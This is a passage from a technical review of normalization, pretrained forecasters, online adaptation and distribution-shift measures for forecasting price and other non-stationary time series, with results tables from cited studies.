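Rounding could matter more for a price series. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 60,000 are 256 apart. If a program stored Bitcoin prices in this format before normalizing them, it would lose many ordinary hourly moves.

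### Testing the parts of RevIN

In March 2026, Berthelier and colleagues published an ablation study of RevIN, in which they removed parts of the method to find out which ones matter. They trained PatchTST, a transformer that groups neighbouring time steps into patches, and varied only the normalization and the loss. They used real data on electricity consumption, solar power and road traffic, and synthetic series that combined a straight trend with a regular cycle. They repeated most experiments with five random starts.

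Both test sets came from later dates than the training data. One covered the same users (or sensors), and the other covered new ones. The table gives the mean squared errors for RevIN without its affine layer. The look-back window was 168 steps and the horizon 24, except for the synthetic data, where they were 40 and 10.

| Test data | No normalization | Dataset-wide scaling | Per-window normalization | Per-window, normalized loss |
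|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, new users | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Electricity, same users | 349.83 | 20.56 | 8.52 | 4.91 |
| Solar, new users | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Solar, same users | 3.05 | 2.30 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Traffic, new users | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Traffic, same users | 15.74 | 6.96 | 8.10 | 8.07 |
| Synthetic, same users | 3.4 million | 1,500 | 4.28 | 4.27 |

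The drop in error on new electricity users, from 23.55 to 0.93, overstates the improvement a price forecaster can expect. That test changes both the date and the user, and new users may consume far more or less than those in the training data. The same-user test, where the error fell from 20.56 to 8.52, is the better comparison for a developer who trains on one share's past and forecasts its future. Averaged over all datasets and window lengths, per-window normalization reduced the unnormalized network's error by 71% for new users and 70% for the same users, while dataset-wide scaling reduced it by 7% and 62%.

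The results without normalization are also hard to interpret. Berthelier and colleagues note that the unnormalized network did not converge in one example from the electricity data, so its large error came at least partly from failed training.

The synthetic series most resemble a rising price, because half of them climb steadily. On these series, per-window normalization cut the error by a factor of more than 300 compared with dataset-wide scaling. The error of DLinear, a linear forecaster that cannot saturate, fell even more, from 1.3 million to 402. Its original error probably came from a wrong slope, which causes larger errors farther from the training data. However, these series are far more predictable than shares because they follow a fixed trend and cycle.

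Normalizing the loss brought a further gain on electricity data. The usual loss compares prices after the normalization has been reversed. Since reversing it multiplies every error by σ_x, the squared error is

(ŷ − y)² = σ_x² · (ẑ − z)²

where ẑ and z are the normalized forecast and the normalized correct answer. In the worked example, a normalized error of 1 adds 4 to the loss at the lower prices and 64 at the higher ones. A loss computed on ẑ and z gives both windows the same weight. Berthelier and colleagues suspect that this equal weighting helps the network generalise, but they did not test the explanation separately. On a long rising series, the usual loss would make the last, most expensive part of the training data count most.

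The learned affine layer made almost no difference. On new electricity users, the errors with it were again 0.93 and 0.59. *Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) had already reported that RevIN works equally well without the layer. Berthelier and colleagues explain why. If future values are, on average, δ standard deviations above the window's mean, the network must produce β + αδ to end up with δ, because the output step exactly reverses the input step. The network therefore has to learn the shift whatever the values of α and β.

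They then tried a version whose output step had its own constants. On synthetic data with a fixed shift, this version reduced the normalized error by about 15% when they set the constants' starting values from the training data. It did not work on real datasets, where the shift varied over time.

On traffic data, dataset-wide scaling gave better forecasts than per-window normalization at every window length. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that traffic levels changed little over time and that per-window normalization pushed the training and test inputs further apart. It raised the energy distance between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from 0.32 to 0.92. But dataset-wide scaling raised it more, to 1.39, and still gave better forecasts. Another possible reason is that a sensor's level contains useful information, which per-window normalization discards.

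### What per-window normalization leaves unsolved

Suppose a regulator caps a price at 420. After 400, 408 and 416, the next price cannot be 424, but the network receives −1, 0, 1, the same input it would receive for 100, 102, 104. Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example of a signal that levels off near a maximum. For ordinary shares, the level may contain weaker information, such as a tendency to fall back from very high prices. Losing this information harms forecasts most inside the training range, because the training data contain no examples from above it and the network could have learned little about those levels anyway.

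Normalization also hides volatility. A window with daily moves of 0.1% and one with moves of 5% look identical to the network if their shapes match. If large moves tend to reverse while small ones continue, the network cannot learn the difference unless the developer provides σ_x as an extra input, and σ_x can itself fall outside its training range.

A conditional shift also remains. The shift δ between a window and the prices that follow it is (μ_y − μ_x)/σ_x, where μ_y is the mean over the horizon. Normalization does not change δ, so it cannot undo a change in the distribution of δ. On solar data, the energy distance between the training and test distributions of such quantities was 0.29 both before and after normalization.

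Bishi and colleagues found the same limitation in Graph WaveNet, a traffic network they had trained only on weekdays. Replacing its dataset-wide constants with per-window ones narrowed the relative gap between its weekday and weekend errors from 43% to 26%, because the weekday forecasts got worse. The weekend forecasts also got worse, with their error rising from 24.67 to 27.85 vehicles per 15 minutes. Networks trained on weekends had an error of 15.60.

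A steep trend creates another problem because future prices can lie far outside the window's range. If the price keeps rising by 8 a day after 400, 408, 416, it will reach 576 in 20 days. That is a normalized value of 21, while the highest normalized value in the window is 1. An LSTM whose normalized output cannot exceed 5 could forecast at most 408 + 5 × 8 = 448. This ceiling rises with the price, unlike the fixed ceiling of 150 in the earlier example, but it is still too low here.

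A longer window reduces the problem. If the price keeps rising steadily, its normalized value 20 days after the window ends is about 5 with a 20-day window, compared with about 14 with a five-day window. But if the market mostly moved sideways during training, few training targets may have been as high as 5, and the network then has to extrapolate in normalized units.

### Methods that restore or forecast the statistics

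*Non-stationary Transformers* responds to the loss of useful information, which it calls over-stationarization. It normalizes each window as RevIN does, without the affine layer, but feeds the original mean and standard deviation back into attention. A transformer's attention scores come from multiplying a matrix of queries Q by one of keys K. The modified scores are

(τQKᵀ + 1Δᵀ) / √d

where d is the length of each key, 1 is a column of ones, and Q and K come from the normalized window. One small network computes the positive number τ from σ_x and the raw window, and another computes the vector Δ from μ_x and the raw window. Together, τ and Δ approximate the scores the transformer would have had without normalization.

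The small networks receive raw levels, so the proof of affine equivariance no longer applies. At a price of 400, they must extrapolate from training prices of at most 90. The method is therefore more attractive when the level is informative and stays within the training range than when the price has moved outside it.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dish-TS*, address the difference between the window and the prices that follow. RevIN uses the window's mean and standard deviation for both. Dish-TS uses one small network to choose a level φ_b and a scale ξ_b for the window, and another to predict a level φ_h and a scale ξ_h for the horizon:

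ŷ = ξ_h · F((x − φ_b) / ξ_b) + φ_h

Here F is the main forecaster. In the simplest version, each level is a weighted sum of the window's values, passed through a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Each scale is the root mean squared distance of the window's values from the corresponding level.

For a three-day window and horizon, the weights −1.5, 1 and 1.5 would continue a straight trend. They turn 100, 102, 104 into a horizon level of 108, the mean of the next three prices on the trend (106, 108 and 110). They likewise turn 400, 408, 416 into 432. The simple version also responds correctly if all prices double, because both levels and both scales double too. If all prices rise by the same amount, it responds correctly only if the weights of each level sum to 1, as they do here.

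The horizon level is hard to learn, so Fan and colleagues add a term to the loss that penalises the squared distance between the predicted level and the horizon's true mean. Without this term, errors grew quickly when windows and horizons were longer than 168 steps. They compared Dish-TS with RevIN on electricity consumption, electrical transformer temperatures and weather, but not on prices, using Autoformer, a transformer for time series, as the main forecaster. The mean squared error was 8% to 36% lower with Dish-TS.

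*Adaptive Normalization for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAN, which divides the window into equal slices and normalizes each by its own mean and standard deviation. A small network then predicts the mean and standard deviation of every future slice, and SAN uses these to convert the normalized forecast back into prices. In an energy consumption example, the mean rose from 0.75 in the window to 1.5 over the horizon. RevIN's reversal step would not add this increase to the forecast.

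Liu and colleagues first train the small network to predict the future statistics, then freeze it and train the main forecaster. To make the means easier to predict, the small network learns how far each future slice's mean will be from the window's overall mean. SAN then adds back the overall mean, multiplied by a learned weight that starts at 1. Liu and colleagues apply dataset-wide standard scaling before SAN. With that scaling, if training changed the weight to 0.98, forecasts at a price of 400 would be 7 too low, the same shortfall as for the ReLU network with that slope. The small network also has to predict future standard deviations from those in the window, which may be outside the training range at high prices.

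Liu and colleagues report that SAN was more accurate than earlier normalization methods with several common forecasters. Their nine datasets include the daily exchange rates of eight countries from 1990 to 2016, which resemble share prices more than electricity or weather data do. *Frequency Adaptive Normalization For Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the mean and standard deviation with the main frequency components of each window, to handle changing seasonal patterns as well. This change may help less with share prices, which have few stable cycles.

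These gains have not displaced RevIN. In their 2026 review of its successors, Berthelier and colleagues conclude that *Non-stationary Transformers* works only with particular models, that Dish-TS and SAN require complicated training, and that no efficient, lightweight replacement has appeared. Research has also concentrated on changes in the inputs, and *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* notes that conditional shift, a change in how the target depends on the inputs, has received comparatively little attention.

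## Models pretrained on many series, and models updated in use

A pretrained forecaster is trained once on many thousands of series and then applied to new ones without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. The pretraining data may contain values far above any price in a user's records, so a price of 400 might no longer be out of range. But these forecasters also normalize each series, which would bring that price within the training range anyway. The evidence so far suggests that normalization is the main reason they can handle new price levels, while more varied training data help with the patterns that remain after normalization.

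### How Chronos and its successors handle large values

Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, trained language-model architectures on about 890,000 series from energy, transport, retail, finance and other fields. A language model picks its next word from a fixed vocabulary, so each value in a series had to become one of a fixed set of symbols. Chronos first divides every value in the look-back window by the window's mean absolute value:

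x̃_i = x_i / s, with s = (|x₁| + … + |x_C|) / C

It then assigns the result to the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced bin centres between −15 and 15. The network gives each bin a probability, and multiplying a bin's centre by s converts it back into a price.

The top bin caps every forecast at 15s. For the window 400, 408, 416, s is 408 and the cap is 6,120. The cap rises with the price, and few prices grow fifteenfold within a forecast horizon. Dogecoin's boom would have been an exception. Given a window of prices below 2 cents, Chronos could not have forecast more than 30 cents, but the price reached about 68 cents.

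Low precision is a more common problem. Neighbouring bins are 30s/4,093 apart, or 0.73% of the window's average price. The S&P 500 typically moved about 1% a day in Sitaula and Opitz's test period, little more than the width of one bin.

Multiplying all prices by four leaves their bins unchanged and makes the forecast four times as high. Adding a constant changes the bins. The prices 100, 102 and 104 fall into three different bins, but 1,100, 1,102 and 1,104 all fall into one, so the network receives a flat line. Ansari and colleagues show this loss of precision with sine waves shifted upwards, and suggest standardizing such series first.

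Scaling also does not remove unfamiliar growth patterns. On synthetic series, Chronos continued a linear trend accurately but struggled with an exponential one, in which the series grows by a steady percentage. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few exponential trends, and suggest taking logarithms first. Chronos also underestimated trends when the window was short. Its median forecast of airline passenger numbers flattened when the model had 120 months of data, but followed the trend more closely when it had 144.

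The model in *Chronos-2* (2025) has no such bins. It standardizes the series with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its recent values and then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses large numbers much as a logarithm does:

u = sinh⁻¹((x − μ) / σ)

In the previous section's example, the price rises by 8 a day from 400 to 408 to 416. If it keeps rising at that rate, it reaches 576 after 20 more days, which has a normalized value of 21. The compression turns 21 into 3.74 and the window's highest value, 1, into 0.88, so the distant price is much closer to familiar values. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives the reverse step, ŷ = σ sinh(û) + μ, which expands errors. An error of 0.1 in the network's output changes the forecast by about 1 near a price of 416 but by about 17 near 576.

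Google's TimesFM also standardizes its input. Bishi and colleagues proved that their normalization makes both models affine equivariant, so the models' forecasts scale with the price regardless of their training data.

### Pretraining without normalization

Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, separated the effect of normalization from that of pretraining. They trained the smallest version of each of four pretrained forecasters (Moirai, Chronos, GTT and LightGTS) from scratch under seven schemes, one without normalization. The data covered electricity, road traffic and weather, but not prices. For each scheme they trained three versions, leaving out a different dataset each time, then forecast the next 24 hours.

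The table gives the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the forecast error by the error of a simple baseline on past data. Familiar datasets are those that contributed training data, though not from the test periods.

| Model | New datasets, per-window | New datasets, none | Familiar datasets, per-window | Familiar datasets, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai | 1.09 | 3.00 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
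| Chronos | 0.85 | 11.31 | 0.72 | 4.66 |
| GTT | 1.03 | 3.41 | 0.73 | 1.52 |
| LightGTS | 1.11 | 19.82 | 1.04 | 8.76 |
| Average | 1.02 | 9.38 | 0.84 | 4.02 |

Training on several datasets with very different magnitudes did not enable the networks to handle a new dataset. Their average error on new datasets was nine times as large without normalization as with it. Unfamiliar magnitudes were not the only cause, because the error was also almost five times as large on familiar datasets. Training on series of such different magnitudes is itself difficult. The collection was also far smaller than the one used to train Chronos, and a much larger collection might have covered more magnitudes.

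Standardizing each training dataset with its own constants gave an average error of 1.06 on new datasets, almost as good as per-window normalization. A new dataset has no training constants, so Ahmed and colleagues computed them from each look-back window when they made forecasts. All six normalization schemes therefore adapted to the current level of the series, so this result does not show that fixed constants are sufficient. Dividing by the window's mean absolute value, as Chronos does, gave an average error of 1.79, mostly because of a poor result with LightGTS. For Chronos itself, the choice of scheme made little difference, with errors between 0.78 and 0.97.

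A squared error in price units again gives the highest prices the most weight, and the imbalance is larger across many series than within one. If two shares make the same percentage moves, one priced at 400 counts 10,000 times as much as one priced at 4. When Ahmed and colleagues computed the loss on normalized values instead, GTT's error fell from 1.62 to 1.03 and LightGTS's from 1.33 to 1.11. They also discarded normalized values beyond 10, because a nearly flat window can produce very large values. For a price forecaster, this cutoff would remove the steepest rises from the training data, including the one that reached 21 in the example above.

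### Pretrained forecasters on share returns

In finance, the largest of these tests used returns, which contain no price level. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) forecasts daily excess returns (returns above the risk-free interest rate) using 34 years of data from 94 countries and regions. The table shows the out-of-sample R-squared of the large Chronos model on American shares, as released and after fine-tuning (further training on financial data).

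| Look-back window | As released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | −46.86% | −17.02% |
| 21 days | −23.84% | −2.30% |
| 252 days | −2.49% | −1.85% |
| 512 days | −1.37% | −1.89% |

A negative value means a larger squared error than a simple baseline. In studies of share returns, the baseline is usually a forecast of zero or of the historical mean return. For daily data, either is close to a persistence forecast of the price. If the baseline here was one of these, Chronos had a squared error roughly 1% to 47% larger than persistence. CatBoost, a combination of decision trees, scored between −0.25% and −0.03%, so it roughly tied with the baseline.

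Forecasts of the wrong size can still rank shares usefully. Rahimikia and colleagues simulated buying the shares with the highest forecasts and selling short those with the lowest. With 512-day windows and before trading costs, this strategy returned 20.17% a year using the released Chronos, 36.84% using a Chronos model they pretrained from scratch on financial returns, and 46.98% using CatBoost. At the highest trading cost they considered, 0.4%, every strategy in their cost tables had a negative risk-adjusted return.

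Wider training data helped in some of these tests. The R-squared of a version of TimesFM rose by 13.47 percentage points at the 512-day window when its training data was expanded from American returns to global returns and company characteristics. Adding synthetic series brought comparable gains, so the size and variety of the data seem to matter in addition to their financial content. Returns have no price level, so the improvement must come from better use of other patterns.

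### Test data the model may have trained on

Zero-shot scores are hard to trust because the test series, or ones closely related to them, may have been in the pretraining data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. One set of Australian electricity data was used to pretrain Lag-Llama and to test Chronos and TimesFM zero-shot. Such overlaps are easy to miss because repositories rename, rescale and resample the same data. In documented cases, leakage improved test scores by more than 50%.

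Leakage can also be indirect. A forecaster trained on German shares from early 2020 can learn the shape of the COVID-19 crash and reproduce it for American shares, without training on any American prices. Meyer and colleagues tested this with a small transformer trained from scratch on 484 series, including seven share indices but not the S&P 500. In one version the indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020.

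Up to 1 May 2020, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190 points on the S&P 500, compared with 217 for the version without it. After that date, the errors were nearly equal, at 108.3 and 108.7. The later data helped in eight of ten random starts. If it made no difference, a result at least that strong would happen by chance about one time in 18. Meyer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz found a larger effect. Rodrigo and Ortiz's model forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with an error of 248 when its training data included bus, road and train traffic from the test period, and 439 without that data. The size of the effect in large pretrained forecasters is still mostly unknown.

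Ansari and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a strict test of Chronos would use only data from after the last pretraining date, but they considered the risk minimal. Meyer and colleagues require test observations to be later than the latest training data of every model in the comparison, and they also require the series to be new.

The rule excludes most historical price booms. A pretrained forecaster may predict the rise of 2020–21 well because its training data included other assets from those months. The rule also leaves little data for testing. If pretraining ended in December 2025, only about 230 trading days were available by early December 2026, and Sitaula and Opitz found even 966 too few to separate good networks from persistence. Rahimikia and colleagues instead avoided overlap between the pretraining and test periods by pretraining a new model for each year on data from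 before that year.

### Periodic retraining

A developer can keep training a model on new prices as they arrive instead of relying on other people's data. This is slower than per-window normalization, which adjusts to a new price level immediately. But the new examples reflect how prices now depend on earlier ones, so updating can respond to a conditional shift, which normalization cannot do.

With periodic retraining, the developer refits the whole model at fixed intervals, on all past data or only the most recent years. Each retraining extends the training range. If a price doubles every year, it reaches twice the maximum training price just before a yearly retraining, but monthly retraining keeps it within about 6% of that maximum.

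A long forecast horizon delays the use of new prices as training inputs. A training pair is complete only when the last of its target prices has arrived, so with a 20-day horizon the newest usable input window ends 20 days ago. The training targets then include today's price, but if the price is doubling yearly, the highest training input is about 5% below it.

Any split by date can have leaks, and retraining adds the risk that the developer tests a model on dates it has since trained on. A fair test takes each day's forecast from the version of the model that existed on that day.

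### Online learning and delayed answers

Online learning updates the weights after every new observation or small batch. The true value for a one-day forecast arrives the next day, but the full outcome of a 20-day forecast takes 20 days, and many experiments have used it before it would have been available. If a program updates the network on Tuesday with the complete outcome of Monday's forecast, it has used 19 of the 20 prices that Tuesday's forecast should predict.

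The size of this effect is visible in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, which introduced a method called OMPB. OMPB keeps the trained forecaster fixed and updates only a small correction to its output. For a single forecast z, the corrected forecast has the form

ŷ = z + g · (wz + c)

where w and c are learned numbers and the gate g, between 0 and 1, can switch the correction nearly off. A penalty discourages large changes.

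The main experiments assume that the true values arrive after one step, even for horizons of 96 steps. An appendix repeats three of these experiments with longer delays, each on data unlike the training data: a second electricity transformer, influenza figures from the COVID-19 years, and New York weather after training on Miami weather. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Delay before answers arrive | Transformer, 96 hours | Influenza, 48 weeks | Weather, 96 hours |
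|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 2.56 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| One step | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Half the horizon | 0.89 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| Full horizon | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| Twice the horizon | 1.86 | 2.07 | 1.62 |

With a delay of the full horizon, which is the realistic case for complete answers, updating still greatly reduced the error on the transformer data but increased it in the other two tests. The weather result is mixed because the mean squared error fell from 2.01 to 1.03, so the updates seem to have removed some large errors while adding many small ones. The researchers also chose the number of training passes for the underlying forecasters partly from scores on the evaluation data, which makes the absolute errors look somewhat better than they should.

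Updating more of the network did not help. On the transformer data with a one-step delay, also updating the forecaster's last layer raised the error from 0.56 to 0.71. In the influenza test with a 48-week horizon, OneNet, an online method that keeps adjusting a combination of forecasters, had an error of 7.39, compared with 2.63 for a convolutional network without updates.

None of these tests isolated the price level or an equivalent. OMPB's correction would probably help little with a forecaster whose output has levelled off, because it receives only the forecast and not the price. The LSTM in the earlier example forecasts 147.8 at a price of 275 and 149.8 at 400. To correct both, the formula would have to stretch a difference of 2 into one of 125. OMPB could instead raise c after each new price, but the corrected forecasts would then lag behind a continuing rise. A ReLU network with a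 slope of 0.98 needs only a mild correction.

### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation also leaves the forecaster fixed and trains small modules that adjust its input, output or both. The methods differ in which true values they use. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes matured targets, whose whole forecast horizon has passed, from partly observed ones.

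Timing is harder to follow here because programs process forecasts in batches. Suppose a batch contains forecasts from five consecutive days, each with a 20-day horizon. Its targets cover days 1 to 24. The next batch starts five days later, and its first forecast covers days 6 to 25. If the program has trained on all targets of the earlier batch, it has trained on 19 of the 20 days in that forecast. Wang and colleagues find that COSA, a recent method, allows this kind of overlap. They propose training only on batches whose last target has already arrived.

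They tested three methods under this rule on electrical transformer data, weather and exchange rates, with five forecasters. Most gains were small. Their own method, FAC, adjusts the frequency components of the input and the forecast. On exchange rates, it reduced the mean squared error by about 4% to 5% at a 192-day horizon and by 2% to 11% at 336 days. They left out the 720-day horizon because the actual values needed would not have been available before the test data ended. The comparison has no persistence forecast, so it does not show whether the adapted models were better than repeating the latest rate. The tests followed each series forward in time and did not separate out-of-range levels from other changes.

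Waiting until all target values had arrived reduced accuracy only slightly. On one transformer dataset, an earlier method called TAFAS had an error of 0.4618 with partly observed targets and 0.4617 without them at the shortest horizon. At the longest, the errors were 0.6820 and 0.6926. Wang and colleagues also compared two ways to use newly arrived values. One trains on them and revises an old forecast, and the other adds them to the look-back window and makes a new forecast with the unchanged model. The new forecast was generally more accurate for the same future dates.

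## Whether measured distribution distance predicts forecast error

Updating a forecaster takes time and new data, so developers want to know in advance which shifts will harm its forecasts. A severity measure quantifies how much the distributions of two datasets differ, and developers often treat a high value as a warning. Such measures easily detect that prices have risen, but in the most direct test so far, they did not identify the shifts that made two pretrained forecasters less accurate.

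### Four measures on the worked example

The simplest measure of distribution distance is the share of validation values outside the training range. Another is the difference between the training and validation means. In the worked example, training prices run from 10 to 90 with a mean of 50, and validation prices run from 150 to 400 with a mean of 275, so the share is 100% and the difference is 225.

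The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares cumulative shares. If F(x) is the share of training prices at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for validation prices, the statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)| over all x

The distance D is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 1. At a price of 100, F is 1 and G is 0, so D is 1.

The Wasserstein-1 distance also depends on how far apart the values are. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes Wasserstein distances as the minimum cost of transforming one distribution into another. For single values, the cheapest method is to pair the lowest training price with the lowest validation price, and so on up to the highest. The distance is the average gap within these pairs:

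W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du

Here F⁻¹(u) is the price at or below which a share u of the training prices lie. In the example, every validation price is above every training price, so all the gaps have the same sign and their average is the difference between the two means, 225.

The table adds a second set of validation prices, which lie just above the training range.

| Measure | Validation prices 150 to 400, mean 275 | Validation prices 95 to 105, mean 100 |
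|---|---|---|
| Share outside the training range | 100% | 100% |
| Difference of means | 225 | 50 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 225 | 50 |

The difference of means and the Wasserstein-1 distance can differ when the ranges overlap. If the training prices are 40 and 60 and the validation prices are 20 and 80, both means are 50, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 20.

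The measured distance can also depend on the units. Standard scaling turns the distance of 225 into 11.25, and min-max scaling turns it into 2.81, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic stays at 1. The energy distance, which Berthelier and colleagues used to compare whole windows, depends on units too. It is twice the average distance between a training window and a validation window, minus both the average distance between two training windows and the average distance between two validation windows.

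These measures work well for showing that two datasets differ. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, for example, reports a mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.751 between data from two electricity transformers to confirm that the datasets suit a test of covariate shift. Predicting how much a forecaster's error will grow is harder.

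### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

A developer can measure the distance between training and test data with a classifier instead of a formula, a method called adversarial validation. *Classification of Stress via Ambulatory ECG and GSR Data* (2022) gives the steps. The developer labels each training example 1 and each test example 0, shuffles them together, trains a classifier on 80% of the mixture and checks it on the rest.

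The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random example from one dataset above a random example from the other. According to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), a score near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the datasets, and a score near 1 means it easily can. In the worked example, the rule "above 100" separates the datasets perfectly, so the AUC is 1. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, it would be 1 even for prices only slightly above the training range.

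A classifier can compare whole windows with many features and help find the features that have shifted. *Lightweight Boosting Models for User Response Prediction Using Adversarial Validation* (2023) trains one classifier per feature and suggests leaving out the features with very high scores. In a price forecaster, this would remove the price itself from the inputs, although the developer could replace it with returns.

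Shuffling can inflate the classifier's score on time series. Five-day windows that start one day apart share four prices, so a flexible classifier can match a held-out window to its neighbours and score well above 0.5 even if the distribution has not shifted. Holding out whole blocks of dates reduces this problem.

A high AUC can also come from a difference that does not harm the model's predictions. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) therefore bases its test on the model in use. The test trains new classifiers of the same type to agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on the new data. If they can disagree much more on the new data than on held-out data from the training distribution, the training data do not determine the right predictions for the new data. The method needs only a few unlabelled examples, but it works only for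 classifiers, and the paper leaves forecasting and other regression tasks to future work.

### Unit-root tests

Many price studies report a unit-root test, such as the augmented Dickey-Fuller test that Daniel used to check SPY prices for random-walk behaviour. *FinTSB* (2025), a benchmark for financial forecasting, gives the regression behind it:

Δs_t = α + βt + γs_{t−1} + δ₁Δs_{t−1} + … + δ_pΔs_{t−p} + ε_t

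Here s_t is the price on day t and Δs_t is its change from the day before. If γ is negative, prices above the trend tend to fall back towards it, but if γ is 0, they do not and the series has a unit root. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error. It does not follow the usual t-distribution when γ is 0, so *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets* (2025) and other studies use special critical values.

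Tests usually fail to reject a unit root in share and cryptocurrency prices but reject it in their changes, as with SPY. *A Deep Learning Framework for Predicting Digital Asset Price Movement* (2020) reported a test statistic of −1.454 for a digital asset's price, too high to reject a unit root even at the 10% level, which required a statistic below −2.566. After differencing, the test rejected the unit root.

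Dataset-wide scaling leaves this result unchanged, as some algebra shows. If z = (s − μ)/σ, substituting s = σz + μ into the regression and dividing by σ gives

Δz_t = (α + γμ)/σ + (β/σ)t + γz_{t−1} + δ₁Δz_{t−1} + … + ε_t/σ

The intercept absorbs the shift, and γ and its standard error stay the same. SPY prices would therefore keep their statistic of −0.23 after standard or min-max scaling, so this scaling does not make share prices stationary.

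Daniel also writes that scaling each 20-day window separately produces non-stationary data, but his test statistics of −41.72 for min-max scaling and −56.90 for standard scaling clearly reject a unit root. This is not surprising, because he joined the scaled windows end to end before testing them. Under standard scaling, each window has a mean of zero, so the combined series cannot drift far from zero.

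A unit-root test is also a poor measure of how severe a shift is, because it describes one series and does not compare two datasets. *DBCM* (2026) reports statistics of −1.90 for a set of exchange rates and −26.68 for weather data, and notes that such values do not directly measure the difference between training and test data. The test can classify a price that rises along a straight line with some noise as stationary, because the test's βt term accounts for the trend, even though the later prices will all be outside the training range. A random walk is non-stationary but can return to earlier prices.

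### The traffic audit

Bishi and colleagues tested whether the Wasserstein-1 distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the difference of means predict worse forecasts. They used the released versions of Chronos-2 and TimesFM without further training. The data came from 1,248 road sensors that record speeds in Los Angeles (METR-LA) and the San Francisco Bay Area (PEMS-BAY) and vehicle counts in San Diego (LargeST-SD).

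They constructed three shifts in each dataset: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from most of the sensors to a group in another location. They computed the severity from the raw readings and the degradation from the mean absolute error (MAE):

degradation = MAE under the shift / MAE under the reference condition − 1

The table gives the results for all nine shifts. The distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

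| Dataset and shift | Wasserstein-1 | Chronos-2 degradation | TimesFM degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles, other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area, weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area, other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
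| San Diego, weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego, other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The off-peak shift had the highest severity in every dataset, yet both models' errors fell. The worst failure over time was on San Diego weekends, which had the lowest severity in that dataset under all three measures.

Bishi and colleagues divided each distance by the largest in its dataset, so that datasets could be compared, and computed the rank correlation between distance and degradation. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Over the 18 combinations of model and shift, it was −0.51 for the Wasserstein-1 distance, −0.24 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and −0.44 for the difference of means. These 18 results are not independent, because the two models were tested on the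 same nine shifts. Averaging the models' results gave a correlation of −0.47 for the Wasserstein-1 distance, with a p-value of 0.20.

Off-peak traffic differs greatly from peak traffic but is easier to predict, so the negative correlation does not mean that severe shifts help a forecaster. When Bishi and colleagues instead measured how much skill the models lost relative to a historical average, the correlation was +0.02. San Diego weekends still had the largest loss, but the Los Angeles sensors no longer counted as a failure because the historical average lost more accuracy there than the models did.

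The same result can also look better or worse depending on the error measure. In San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third, but its relative error rose by 63% because there were few vehicles on the road.

When prices rise, absolute errors would overstate the link between distribution distance and forecast error, because they grow with the price level even if percentage errors stay the same. A developer could then find a strong positive correlation between distance and error although no forecaster had become worse relative to a persistence forecast.

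The audit covers only traffic data, two models and nine shifts. With nine points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so a correlation of +0.02 is compatible with a moderately strong relation. The result for the other San Diego sensors also changed sign when the researchers grouped them differently. The audit therefore gives clear cases in which the measures failed, but only a rough estimate of how often they fail.

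### The failure on San Diego weekends

The weekend shift also changed which model was best. Bishi and colleagues compared the rankings of six models with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

On San Diego weekends, τ was 0.333, so 5 of the 15 pairs reversed order. Chronos-2 fell from second to fifth, and the historical average moved ahead of both pretrained models. A developer who used weekday data to choose between the pretrained models and the historical average would have made the wrong choice for weekends. For the other eight shifts, τ was at least 0.867.

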